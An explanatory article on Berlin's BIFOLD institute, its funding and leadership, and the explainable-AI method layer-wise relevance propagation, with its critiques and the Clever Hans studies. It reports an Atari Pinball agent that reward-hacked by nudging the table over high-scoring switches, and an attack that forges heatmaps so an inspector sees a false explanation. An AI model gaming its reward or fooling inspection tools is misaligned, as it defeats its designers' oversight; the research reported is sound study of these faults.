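# BIFOLD: The Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data and Its Work on Explainable AI

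## The institute: founding, funding, leadership and partners

The Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD) is an artificial intelligence research institute at Technische Universität Berlin (TU Berlin). It works on machine learning, in which a computer learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, and on data management, which covers the systems that store, move and process data. It is one of Germany's six national AI centres, and the federal government and the State of Berlin jointly fund it.

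BIFOLD's best-known research is on explainable AI, which tries to show what a trained model based a prediction on. Berlin researchers developed one such method, layer-wise relevance propagation, and used it to expose "Clever Hans" predictors, models that get the right answer for the wrong reasons. Much of this work predates BIFOLD or its permanent funding and was done at the centres that preceded it and at partner institutes.

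### Two centres become one

BIFOLD was formed by merging two centres at TU Berlin. The Berlin Big Data Center had received federal project money from 2014, and the Berlin Center for Machine Learning from 2018. Klaus-Robert Müller co-directed the Big Data Center and directed the Center for Machine Learning. The federal research ministry, Berlin's government and the university announced the merger on 15 January 2020 in a joint release, TU Berlin's *KI-Leuchtturm in Berlin* (2020). In the release, Anja Karliczek, then the federal research minister, named the transparency and explainability of AI systems as one focus of the new institute and said this set Germany apart from AI research sites on other continents.

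Sources disagree about the founding year. BIFOLD's profile page dates the merger to 2019, while TU Berlin's *Multi-million funding for AI research “made in Berlin”* (2022) dates the institute to 2020. The difference probably arises because the federal funding announced in January 2020 covered 2019 to 2022. Fraunhofer HHI, a partner institute, dates its BIFOLD project from July 2018, presumably because it counts the work under the earlier centre.

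Both directors gave their reasons for the merger at the announcement, and BIFOLD's *Message from the Directors* reproduces their speeches. Volker Markl, a database researcher, argued that "the best algorithms will not help us" unless someone also builds the systems that deliver real data to them. His examples were data from a carmaker's vehicles around the world and patient records spread across hospitals. Data protection law or technical limits can prevent anyone from copying such data to one place, so the analysis has to run where the data is stored. Sensors also produce more data than the world's cloud computers could store, so Markl proposed processing the readings near the sensor and sending on only what a given analysis needs.

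At a January 2020 ceremony to thank the funders, Müller said that until about four years earlier people had complained that deep learning was a black box, and that "our centre" had changed this by solving a difficult mathematical problem. Only the Big Data Center existed at that time, so the credit belongs to that predecessor. Müller added that anyone could now use the technique to make AI methods safe and trustworthy, which is a large claim for an explanation method.

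### From project grants to a permanent budget

With the merger, the federal ministry added 18 million euros to the two centres' existing grants, bringing BIFOLD's federal funding for 2019 to 2022 to over 32 million. Berlin promised eight new AI professorships at TU Berlin and Freie Universität Berlin and had already set aside 3.5 million euros for them. The increase in federal funding was part of a national programme. The Bernstein Network's *Novel cutting-edge AI research Centre in Berlin is funded* (2020) reports that the government doubled the 64 million euros it had planned for its AI centres over those four years.

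All of this was temporary project funding. On 13 November 2020 the federal government and five states, including Berlin, agreed to set up five national AI centres. They reached the agreement in the Joint Science Conference, where the federal and state governments coordinate research policy. After a scientific review, a joint committee set the level of permanent funding on 17 December 2021. Since 1 July 2022 BIFOLD has received 22 million euros a year in institutional funding, half from the federal government and half from Berlin. According to TU Berlin, the five centres receive between 19.2 and 22 million euros each per year from 2023, which puts BIFOLD at the top of the range.

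The federal government's share rose from an average of a little over 8 million euros a year to 11 million. Most of the growth in funding came from Berlin, which now matches the federal contribution.

For 2026 there is a figure for the national centres as a group. The German government's research report, Bundesbericht Forschung und Innovation's *Schlüsseltechnologien und technologische Souveränität* (2026), puts it at about 120 million euros a year for all six, again split evenly between the federal government and the host states. That averages 20 million per centre, which fits BIFOLD's 22 million but does not confirm that its own budget has stayed the same. Besides BIFOLD, the six are:

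- the Munich Center for Machine Learning
- the Lamarr Institute in North Rhine-Westphalia
- ScaDS.AI in Dresden and Leipzig
- the Tübingen AI Center
- the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), the only one of the six that is not a university centre

Permanent funding allowed the institute to hire. According to BIFOLD's *Berlin AI Square*, an account of a visit by Berlin's economics senator in September 2025, its staff grew from 87 in 2022 to nearly 240, including 92 doctoral researchers. The institute also gained five new professorships in that period and planned three more for 2026. Its profile page lists more than 150 employees, which may be an older or narrower count.

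### Who runs it

Markl and Müller have directed BIFOLD together since the merger, one for each half of its subject.

Markl holds the chair of database systems at TU Berlin and worked earlier at IBM's Almaden research centre, where some of Markl's ideas went into commercial products. From 2010 to 2019 Markl led Stratosphere, a publicly funded project that gave rise to Apache Flink. Flink is free stream-processing software, which analyses data as they arrive, without first collecting them in a database. It won the 2023 Systems Award of SIGMOD, the main professional association for data management research. Boston University's *I am a co-recipient of the ACM SIGMOD’23 Systems Award!* names fifteen people, including Markl, and the wider Flink community as recipients. The German National Academy of Sciences Leopoldina elected Markl a member in March 2026, according to BIFOLD's *Prof. Dr. Volker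 Markl*.

Müller studied physics, took a doctorate in computer science in 1992 and has been a professor at TU Berlin since 2006. In *Prof. Dr. Klaus-Robert Müller*, the German Research Foundation (DFG) credits him and Vladimir Vapnik with setting out the principles of support vector machines in the 1990s. These classifiers separate two groups of examples by the boundary with the widest margin on either side. Müller's later work includes deep neural networks, explainable AI and machine learning for physics and chemistry, for example to predict solutions of the Schrödinger equation, which governs how electrons behave in a molecule.

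The foundation awarded Müller a 2026 Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz Prize, Germany's most prestigious research award, worth 2.5 million euros. According to BIFOLD's *Fundamental research shaping modern AI*, Müller planned at the time of the ceremony on 18 March to spend part of the money on connecting the group's quantum chemistry models with laboratory experiments. Müller also wanted the group's tissue-analysis models to use other kinds of medical data, such as radiology.

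In April 2026 the institute added three deputy directors, whose fields lie mostly outside explainable AI. BIFOLD (2026) introduces them as Begüm Demir, who analyses satellite data, Konrad Rieck, who works on machine learning and computer security, and Alexander Meyer, a heart surgeon and professor of AI in medicine. An advisory board followed on 1 May. Its role is consultative, and its first term runs for three years. The members named by BIFOLD (2026) are:

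- Nesime Tatbul of Intel Labs and MIT
- Cecilia Clementi of Freie Universität Berlin
- Yannis Ioannidis of the University of Athens
- Masashi Sugiyama, who directs Japan's national AI research centre, RIKEN AIP

### What the groups work on

BIFOLD has 14 research groups. By field they divide as follows.

| Field | Groups |
|---|---|
| Data systems | Database systems and information management; data integration and preparation; management of data science processes; big data engineering; distributed stream processing |
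| Machine learning | Machine learning; probabilistic modelling and inference |
| Security | Machine learning and security |
| Medicine | AI in clinical medicine; machine learning in pathology; explainable machine learning in medicine; biomedical sensing |
| Earth observation | Big data analytics for Earth observation |
| Molecular simulation | Machine learning for quantum molecular simulation |

Only one BIFOLD group has explainability in its name, though Müller's machine learning group also lists interpretable methods among its topics. The largest set of groups works on data systems.

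A recent result from that block is MEMPHIS, a system by Arnab Phani and MatthiasBöhm that reduces repeated computation. Someone developing a model often runs nearly the same analysis many times with small changes, and each run repeats most of the steps of the one before. MEMPHIS records how each intermediate result was computed and reuses the stored result when a later step would repeat the computation. Other tools could already do this within a single computing environment, but machine learning jobs now spread over ordinary processors, graphics chips and clusters of machines, which differ in memory and in the time it takes to move data between them. MEMPHIS manages stored results across all of these and chooses which to reuse, move or delete.

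In the paper's experiments on a wide range of machine learning tasks, programs ran up to 9.6 times faster than with existing approaches, according to BIFOLD's *Memphis paper receives 2026 ACM SIGMOD Research Highlight Award* (2026). The code is part of Apache SystemDS, an open-source machine learning system.

NebulaStream, a stream processing engine for sensor networks, is closer to Markl's 2020 argument. Researchers from BIFOLD, Markl's university group and DFKI built it and released its source code in July 2025.

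Rieck's security group studies how to use machine learning to recognise malicious software and network intruders, and how to defend machine learning itself against attack. Malware detectors need this defence because an attacker can keep altering a malicious program until the detector lets it through. High accuracy on old samples is therefore weak evidence that a detector will hold up against someone trying to evade it.

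The Earth observation group builds methods for searching and analysing large satellite archives, with uses in environmental monitoring and climate research. The molecular simulation group models how the atoms in a molecule move.

### Partners and companies

Charité, Berlin's university hospital, is BIFOLD's institutional partner. It provides medical expertise and clinical data. It also hosts one of the five professorships created since 2022 and is due to host one of the three planned for 2026. TU Berlin's *Bifold Opening Ceromony* reports that when the partners celebrated the permanent funding in September 2022, Charité's chief executive, Heyo Kroemer, said that clinical data needed fundamental improvement before they could benefit patients, and that BIFOLD was developing the analytics for this.

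For explainable AI, the more important partner is the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI), an applied research institute a short walk away. One link is Wojciech Samek, who heads HHI's AI department, has been a professor at TU Berlin since May 2022 and is a BIFOLD fellow, meaning a researcher with a post elsewhere who takes part in BIFOLD's work. Samek's involvement began in 2014 with the predecessor projects, according to BIFOLD's *I want to move beyond purely ‘Explaining’ AI*. A paper by Samek can therefore count as the work of HHI, TU Berlin and BIFOLD. Fraunhofer HHI (2024) says Samek has made HHI a global leader in explainable AI over the past decade, so HHI also has a claim to the Berlin work on the subject.

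Other universities have taken part from the start. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *New AI institute BIFOLD* (2020) lists Freie Universität and Humboldt-Universität in Berlin, along with the universities of Potsdam and Braunschweig. FOKUS, another Fraunhofer institute, contributed its director, Manfred Hauswirth, who works on drawing logical conclusions from data that keep changing. For example, if two drivers are in a van at the Brandenburg Gate, it follows that the drivers are there too, but that conclusion holds only until the van moves on.

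BIFOLD's ties to industry include the spin-offs Aignostics and X-Cardiac. Aignostics develops AI for pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples. X-Cardiac, which Meyer founded, builds devices that predict complications after heart surgery. BIFOLD and Charité also work with the carmaker BMW on analysing vital signs.

Other companies are research partners. The news items in BIFOLD's *Prof. Dr. Klaus-Robert Müller* include several joint projects with Google DeepMind. One of them, AligNet, published in *Nature* in November 2025, changes image models so that they group objects more like people do. Another produced a model that simulates large biological molecules with the accuracy of quantum mechanics. Aignostics helped develop a method for predicting the survival of lung cancer patients, also published in 2025. The company sells products in the same field, so it has a commercial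 interest in such results.

BIFOLD's closest corporate partners in data management are two American companies, Snowflake and Databricks. In September 2026 the three launched a network for data researchers and practitioners in the Berlin area.

### Basic terms

A **neural network** is a mathematical function made of many small units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit receives numbers from the layer before it. It multiplies each number by a **weight**, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common choice of function replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums alone. The result is the unit's **activation**, which the next layer takes as input. For a unit with two inputs x₁ and x₂, weights w₁ and w₂ and constant b, the activation is

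a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b).

With weights 3 and −1, a constant of 0 and inputs 2 and 1, the sum is 6 − 1, so the activation is 5. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards, while the activations change with each input.

A **gradient** is the list of rates at which an output changes as each number it depends on changes slightly. In the example, the gradient with respect to the inputs is (3, −1), so raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the activation by 0.3, and raising x₂ by 0.1 lowers it by 0.1. Training uses the gradient of the network's error with respect to its weights. A program calculates this gradient, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over many examples.

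A gradient measures sensitivity, not contribution. If x₂ in the example is 0, it adds nothing to the sum, but its gradient is still −1 because a small change in it would change the result.

**Explainable AI** (XAI) covers methods that show what a trained model based a prediction on. For a model that classifies photographs, an explanation might mark the parts of the picture that counted for or against the label "horse".

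A **foundation model** is a large model trained on broad data that people use to build many applications. GPT and Llama are foundation models for text. Müller's group has helped develop two for science, SO3LR for quantum chemistry and Atlas-2 for microscope images of tissue. Because many applications share one model, a fault it picks up in training can appear in all of them.

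## How layer-wise relevance propagation explains a prediction

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes a model's output score backward through its layers and divides it among the inputs. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method several years before BIFOLD existed. The six authors, who included Müller and Samek, worked at Fraunhofer HHI, TU Berlin, Charité and universities in Seoul and Singapore. The first author, Sebastian Bach, later published as Sebastian Lapuschkin.

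### The question and the basic rule

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 5 for "cat". Bach and colleagues wanted to know how much each pixel contributed to that score. LRP assigns each pixel, and each unit inside the network, a share of the score called its **relevance**. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the cat and negative relevance as evidence against it. A **heatmap** is a picture that colours each pixel by its relevance.

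Several earlier methods mapped gradients, which measure only how sensitive the classifier's score is to changes in each pixel. Bach and colleagues objected that a gradient has no direct relation to the score. For a picture of a cat, the gradient may point toward an even more cat-like picture, but the aim is to explain what separates this picture from one that the classifier cannot decide on.

Their main requirement is **conservation**, which means that relevance adds up to the same total in every layer:

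f(x) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σᵢ Rᵢ = … = Σₚ Rₚ

Here f(x) is the output score, j runs over the units of one layer, i over the units of the layer below it, and p over the input pixels.

Conservation alone does not settle how to divide the score. Spreading it evenly over all pixels would satisfy the equation, and so would giving all of it to the first pixel, as Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. Bach and colleagues therefore divided relevance according to what each unit had sent forward. A unit i with activation aᵢ sends aᵢwᵢⱼ to unit j in the next layer, where wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection. It gets back the same proportion of j's relevance:

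Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

The sum over k covers every unit that feeds into j. The calculation starts with the output unit, whose relevance is the score, and takes a single backward pass. If a unit also adds a constant, that constant absorbs part of the relevance, so conservation holds only approximately.

Bach and colleagues defined LRP by its constraints, not by this formula, so several rules qualify as LRP. They also applied LRP to an older type of image classifier. In one test, they trained such a classifier to detect polygons in pictures that might also contain circles. The heatmap showed positive relevance around the polygons, slightly negative relevance around the circles and almost none elsewhere, although the training labels did not include the shapes' locations.

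### One prediction under four rules

A small network shows how much the choice of rule matters. It has two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, 2x₁ − 0.5x₂)

f = h₁ + 2h₂

For the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the hidden units are 3 and 1 and the output is 5.

Under the basic rule, h₁ has relevance 3 and h₂ has relevance 2, because those are the amounts they added to the output. Unit h₁ received 1 from x₁ and 2 from x₂, so its relevance goes back in those amounts. Unit h₂ received 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, which sum to 1. Its relevance is 2, twice that sum, so each amount doubles and 4 goes back to x₁ and −2 to x₂. Adding the amounts from both units gives x₁ a relevance of 5 and x₂ a relevance of 0.

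Multiplying each input by its gradient gives the same answer. The gradient is (5, 0) and the inputs are 1 and 2, so the products are again 5 and 0. This holds for any network built from such max(0, ·) units, as Sixt and Landgraf (2022) recount in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. LRP began as an alternative to gradients, but its simplest rule thus reproduces a gradient method, including the noise that gradients show in deep networks.

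The zero for x₂ also does not show that this input raised the output by 2 through h₁ and lowered it by 2 through h₂.

The **gamma rule**, which Montavon and other LRP authors added in 2019, gives more influence to positive contributions. It replaces each weight w with w + γw⁺, where w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. With γ = 1, the weight from x₁ to h₂ rises from 2 to 4 while the negative weight stays the same. The contributions to h₂ become 4 and −1, so the rule splits its relevance of 2 into about 2.67 and −0.67. As γ grows, the negative share approaches zero and the rule approaches the **z⁺ rule**, which passes relevance only along positive contributions.

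The **epsilon rule** limits how much relevance is magnified when a unit's inputs nearly cancel. If a unit receives 10 from one input and −9.9 from another, they sum to only 0.1, and the basic rule multiplies the unit's relevance by 100 and −99. Bach and colleagues added a small number ε to the denominator, or subtracted it if the denominator was negative. With ε = 1, the factors fall to about 9.1 and −9. However, some relevance is lost at each step. In the worked example, ε = 1 absorbs 2.29 of the original 5, though in practice people choose a much smaller ε relative to the sums.

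| Rule | Relevance of h₁, h₂ | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3, 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 3, 2 | 3.67 | 1.33 | 5 |
| z⁺ | 3, 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 2.5, 1.67 | 2.29 | 0.42 | 2.71 |

None of these answers is simply correct. Setting x₂ to zero leaves the output at 5, which matches the 0 that the basic rule assigns to x₂. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3, which matches the z⁺ rule rather than the basic rule's 5. The basic rule is suited to finding the net effect of each input, and the z⁺ rule to finding everything that supported the score.

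Researchers often use different rules in different layers. Transformers, the networks behind language models, need additional rules. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) treats the choice of rule for each layer as a design decision that users should justify. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) selects the combination of rules that performs best for each model on a test of faithfulness. Such tests typically hide the inputs with the highest relevance and measure how far the model's score falls.

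### Deep Taylor decomposition as a justification

Montavon and colleagues acknowledged that the choice among rules had been mainly heuristic, and they proposed deep Taylor decomposition as a mathematical basis for that choice. The Berlin Big Data Center, one of BIFOLD's two predecessors, partly funded their work.

A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point by its value there plus, for each input, the slope times the distance moved. If the function is zero at the chosen point, called the root point, the whole output comes from the slope terms, and each term can serve as its input's relevance. For a picture of a building, a good root point would be the same picture with the building blurred out. Finding such a point for a whole network is slow and sometimes impossible, so Montavon and colleagues made a separate expansion for each unit.

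Unit h₂ in the example shows how this leads to the z⁺ rule. The method finds a point where h₂ is zero by lowering only the inputs with positive weights. It holds x₂ at 2 and lowers x₁ from 1 to 0.5, where 2x₁ − 0.5x₂ reaches zero. The slope of 2 times the distance of 0.5 gives 1, which is the unit's entire activation. All of its relevance therefore goes to x₁, as it does under the z⁺ rule.

Montavon and colleagues proved that this rule conserves relevance and never assigns a negative value in networks with one hidden layer. They also trained a network to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. All the methods they compared assigned most of the relevance to the correct digit, but the gradient-based heatmap also marked the edge of the image, which contained no information.

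Sixt and Landgraf, of Freie Universität Berlin, showed that this justification is weaker than it looks. If the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the method reduces to a form of gradient times input. If they move with the input, the theory permits any explanation. The expansion is also valid only if the root point lies in the same region as the input, where the network's slopes do not change. Sixt and Landgraf computed root points for 1,000 inputs to a small network, and every rule they tried placed some root points outside the input's region. This shows that the rules do not guarantee a valid root point, but because the network had random weights, it does not show how often the problem occurs in trained networks.

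*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) proposes another possible foundation for LRP. It treats conservation as a fixed constraint and selects the flow of relevance closest to a reference flow. Each LRP rule corresponds to a different reference flow, which gives the rules a common derivation, but someone still has to choose the reference.

### Do heatmaps depend on the whole network?

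The last layers of a classifier decide between classes, so an explanation should change when those layers change. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, in some runs layer by layer, and compared the heatmaps before and after.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) ran this kind of test on LRP and related methods in *When Explanations Lie*. Heatmaps from the z⁺ rule hardly changed, even when the randomisation went well below the top layers. The problem also appeared in the trained network, where the heatmap explaining "Persian cat" for one photograph was almost identical to the one explaining "King Charles spaniel".

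This happens because the z⁺ rule passes on only positive shares. In the worked example, h₁ gives a third of its relevance to x₁ and h₂ gives all of it, so x₁ receives between 33% and 100% of the total, whatever happens in the layers above. Adding another layer on top, with one unit that splits its relevance evenly between h₁ and h₂ and one that splits it three to one, narrows that range to between 50% and 67%. Sixt and colleagues proved that under fairly general conditions the range keeps shrinking toward a single pattern as layers are added. The top layers can then change only the overall strength of the heatmap, which researchers usually remove by rescaling.

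The basic rule avoids this problem because it also passes on negative relevance. A common compromise is to use the basic rule in the last layers and a rule like z⁺ in the earlier ones. Sixt and colleagues found that, on the image network VGG-16, this combination made heatmaps respond to changes in the weights, but mainly by strengthening or weakening coarse regions. The combination did not solve the problem on the deeper ResNet-50.

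Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) defended LRP in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They showed that the usual measure of similarity between heatmaps gives noisy heatmaps better scores, so a method that produced random dots would do very well on these sanity checks. Three of the paper's six authors, including Müller and Samek, gave BIFOLD as an affiliation.

They also argued that a partly randomised network keeps much of its old behaviour, so a faithful heatmap should stay similar too. Some networks have connections that carry signals around a layer, and strong activations from the lower layers tend to dominate even when the weights above them are random. In one such network, ResNet-34, the scores for 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original scores after they randomised a layer.

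For their own comparison, Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 regions with the highest relevance, one after another, in each of 1,000 photographs. Several versions of LRP found regions that mattered more to the prediction than those found by the gradient or by gradient times input. Binder and colleagues accepted randomisation as a yes-or-no check but rejected it as a way to rank methods. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld added in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the results of randomisation checks also depend on the task and data.

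These replies weaken the randomisation test, but they do not explain why a trained network should produce the same heatmap for a cat and a spaniel. Sixt and Landgraf later found the same fault on a benchmark of questions about images, where the z⁺ heatmaps for a wrong answer looked the same as those for the right one. Samek and his co-authors, who built the benchmark, had reported that the problem did not arise there.

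The objection is therefore strong against using the z⁺ rule throughout a deep network and weaker against LRP in general. In one of their demonstrations, Binder and colleagues used the basic rule at the top of the network and the gamma rule in most of the layers below.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that these heatmaps show what information from the input the network used and do not score each input. If so, their values would not be the shares of the output that LRP is supposed to provide.

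### Forged heatmaps

The Berlin group itself found another weakness, which is that a heatmap can be changed almost at will. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber, Müller and colleagues (2019) altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. The network's output stayed nearly the same, but the heatmap now matched that of a cat picture.

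They did this by adjusting the pixels step by step to make the following quantity as small as possible:

‖H(x′) − T‖² + λ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

Here x is the original image and x′ the altered one, H(x′) is the new heatmap, T is the heatmap the attacker wants, and g is the network's output. The number λ sets how strongly the procedure keeps the output from changing. Dombrowski and colleagues tested six explanation methods, including LRP with the z⁺ rule in all but the first layer, on 100 images each. The predicted class never changed.

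They traced the weakness to the sharp bends that max(0, ·) units put into a network's output. Near such a bend, a tiny change in the input can change the gradient a great deal while the score stays the same. They therefore replaced these units with a smooth curve when computing the heatmap and left the classifier unchanged. This recovered the original heatmaps and made new forgeries harder, even for an attacker who knew about the smoothing. Their proof covers only the gradient method, so for LRP the evidence for both the cause and the fix is experimental.

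The attacker must be able to compute with the model and must alter the image on purpose. The attack is weak evidence of how reliable heatmaps are on ordinary photographs, but it matters a great deal when the party being inspected supplies the images.

### Inputs that say nothing about the target

Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise, and a second sensor records only the noise. With a signal of 1 and noise of 3, the readings are x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3. The best model subtracts the second reading from the first, so f = x₁ − x₂ = 1, and the basic rule gives relevances of 4 and −3. The second reading gets a relevance of −3 even though, on its own, it contains no information about the signal. If the noise rises to 10, the output is still 1, but the relevances become 11 and −10.

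Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that an explanation method should mark an input as important only if that input is statistically associated with the target. LRP and deep Taylor decomposition fail this requirement, as do most popular alternatives. The lead author, Stefan Haufe, works at TU Berlin, Charité and Germany's national metrology institute, so this dispute, too, is partly among Berlin researchers.

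One of their examples is a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may use age to correct the reading. A doctor who saw high relevance on age might wrongly reject the model. Similarly, relevance on a person's sex could mean that a hiring model discriminates, or that it is removing the influence of sex from another input.

Haufe and colleagues add that faithfulness tests have the same flaw. Hiding x₂ in the sensor example changes the output from 1 to 4, so such a test would count x₂ as important. The image-blurring results of Binder and colleagues are therefore evidence about what the model responds to, not about what is informative in the data.

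The best defence of LRP is that it was designed to answer the first of these questions. The model does subtract x₂, and −3 is the exact amount. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly traces the failures of explanation methods in general to questions they were not designed to answer. This defence supports using heatmaps to describe a model, but not to discover the causes of a disease or decide what to treat.

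In 2018 Pieter-Jan Kindermans, Müller and others had already shown that LRP can mislead even for linear models when the inputs contain noise. They proposed PatternAttribution, which uses the data to estimate which part of an input carries the signal. Sixt and colleagues then found that its heatmaps, like those of the z⁺ rule, barely depend on a network's upper layers. Haufe and colleagues favour a related approach that compares the model with each input separately. It correctly gives x₂ no importance in the sensor example, and newer versions extend it to nonlinear models.

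It is unclear how often suppressors distort real explanations. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports that various methods failed on artificial data built to contain suppressors, but says that the effect in practice is hard to estimate and probably differs between fields.

The problem also affects the search for models that rely on the wrong cues. If a heatmap highlights a watermark, the model may be using the watermark as a shortcut because it tends to appear with one label. But the watermark could also be a suppressor that helps the model filter out irrelevant variation. *Feature salience* (2026) concludes that heatmaps alone cannot distinguish the two cases. An investigator also has to check the data, starting with whether the watermark appears more often with one label than another.

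## Clever Hans predictors: how they were found and corrected

**Clever Hans predictors** are right on the test data because they use a cue unrelated to the real task. They are named after a horse that supposedly did arithmetic and gave its answers by pawing the ground. The answers were right, but according to heise online's *Smart Hans effect*, Hans could tell from the trainer when to stop and could not answer correctly without that help.

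Developers usually test a classifier on examples held back from the same collection they used for training. If a misleading cue runs through the collection, the test examples contain it too, and a classifier that uses it scores higher. In an experiment by Delzer and Bender (2026), reported in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, a network had to tell whether a small red square was dark or bright. In 98% of the training pictures, the brightness of the background indicated the answer. The network scored 97.5% on held-back pictures with the same pattern, but 51.1%, about as good as guessing, when every combination of square and background was equally common.

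Someone has to suspect the background before they can build that second test. The Berlin researchers used heatmaps to look for cues nobody had suspected.

### A source tag and a pinball table

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) established the term "Clever Hans predictor" in machine learning. It appeared ten months before the merger that created BIFOLD was announced, and its authors worked mainly at Fraunhofer HHI and TU Berlin.

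The researchers compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of small image patches. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs, and both classifiers recognised horses with high accuracy. The LRP heatmap for the neural network highlighted the horse and its rider, while the one for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the lower left corner of the picture, which contained a source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed that it appeared almost only with horses.

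When Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of the pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction weakened greatly, while the neural network's stayed almost unchanged. When they added the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

These edits are better evidence than the heatmap. *Feature salience* directly tested whether heatmaps can reveal this kind of fault. It used networks trained to tell cats from dogs under three conditions: a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, a watermark on half of each, and no watermarks. Only the first group of networks could use the watermark as a shortcut, and their performance fell sharply when it stopped being informative. Yet in all three conditions, the watermarked area of a test image received roughly twice the average relevance. Whether the watermark had been informative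 in training explained at most 3% of the variation between the first two conditions.

The researchers also reversed the colour encoding, so that bright pixels had small values and dark pixels large ones. The pictures looked the same, but LRP with the epsilon rule now gave the watermark less relevance than the same area without it. This is expected because the method is close to multiplying each input by its gradient, which gives almost no relevance to a pixel stored as nearly zero. The experiment covered one type of network with default settings and ignored the sign of the relevance. Even so, it gives a second reason, besides suppressor variables, not to rely on a highlighted watermark alone. The horse result holds up because changing the tag changed the classifier's prediction.

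The same study found a different kind of shortcut in a network that had learned to play the Atari game Pinball by trial and error, with the score as its reward. The network scored better than human players. As training went on, relevance in its heatmaps became concentrated on a few high-scoring switches, with none on the flippers. Recordings of the games showed why. The network moved the ball over one switch four times to activate a score multiplier, then nudged the table to keep the ball passing back and forth over a switch. A real pinball machine would register a tilt after a few strong nudges, but the game's software allowed them.

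This is an early example of what AI safety researchers call reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. The strategy raised the score very effectively, so researchers could not detect the problem from the score.

### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

Checking heatmaps one at a time is slow, and a person may happen to look only at images without the misleading cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore introduced **spectral relevance analysis** (SpRAy), which clusters many heatmaps to reveal the different strategies a model uses. It works as follows:

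1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of interest, such as all the horse pictures.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to one small size, which speeds up the analysis and leaves fewer numbers to compare.
3. Group similar heatmaps by spectral clustering.
4. Use gaps between eigenvalues to find clusters that are clearly separate.
5. Show those clusters to a person, who judges whether each strategy makes sense.

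Spectral clustering starts from a table S of the similarity between every pair of heatmaps. In the version Delzer and Bender describe, it then computes the matrix

L = I − D⁻¹S

where I is the identity matrix and D lists each heatmap's total similarity to the others. The eigenvalues of L, a set of numbers that characterise the matrix, indicate how many groups there are. Suppose four heatmaps form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.1 between heatmaps from different pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.33, 1.83 and 1.83. Two small values followed by a jump indicate two groups. If the pairs had nothing in common, the first two values would both be exactly 0.

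For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four strategies for recognising a horse:

- a horse and rider
- a source tag in an upright picture
- a source tag in a wide picture
- hurdles and other surroundings typical of horse riding

It also found a fault in the neural network, which had looked sound on the horse pictures. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of the others. For aeroplanes, the padding was usually plain blue because it continued the sky, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

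SpRAy is less dependable when the cue is subtle or rare. Delzer and Bender, of TU Berlin's machine learning group, tried using it to label which images contained a known misleading cue. They tested nine versions of five image collections and got no usable labels for four of them. Labels were consistently accurate only for the red squares. For pictures of smiling and unsmiling faces with a watermark of varying strength, 20% of the labels in one small group were correct.

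The test was deliberately hard, as only 10 of 1,000 images in most of the collections represented each rare combination of class and cue. It also showed how much SpRAy depends on the person using it. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender drew the cluster boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots. They already knew which cue they were looking for, and doubted that someone without this knowledge could get the same results.

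Some of SpRAy's failures may have revealed real shortcuts that the researchers had not planned. In a set of tissue images, it picked out a black bar covering part of a few pictures instead of the difference in colour between images from two hospitals. In a set of portraits, it grouped people by background colour instead of gender.

Heatmaps also show only where the relevant pixels are, not what matters about them. A patch of sky could be relevant because of its colour, its smoothness or its position at the edge. Clustering the relevance of units deeper in the network can separate features that overlap in the picture, but people can no longer view the result as a heatmap.

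### Faults in models trained without labels

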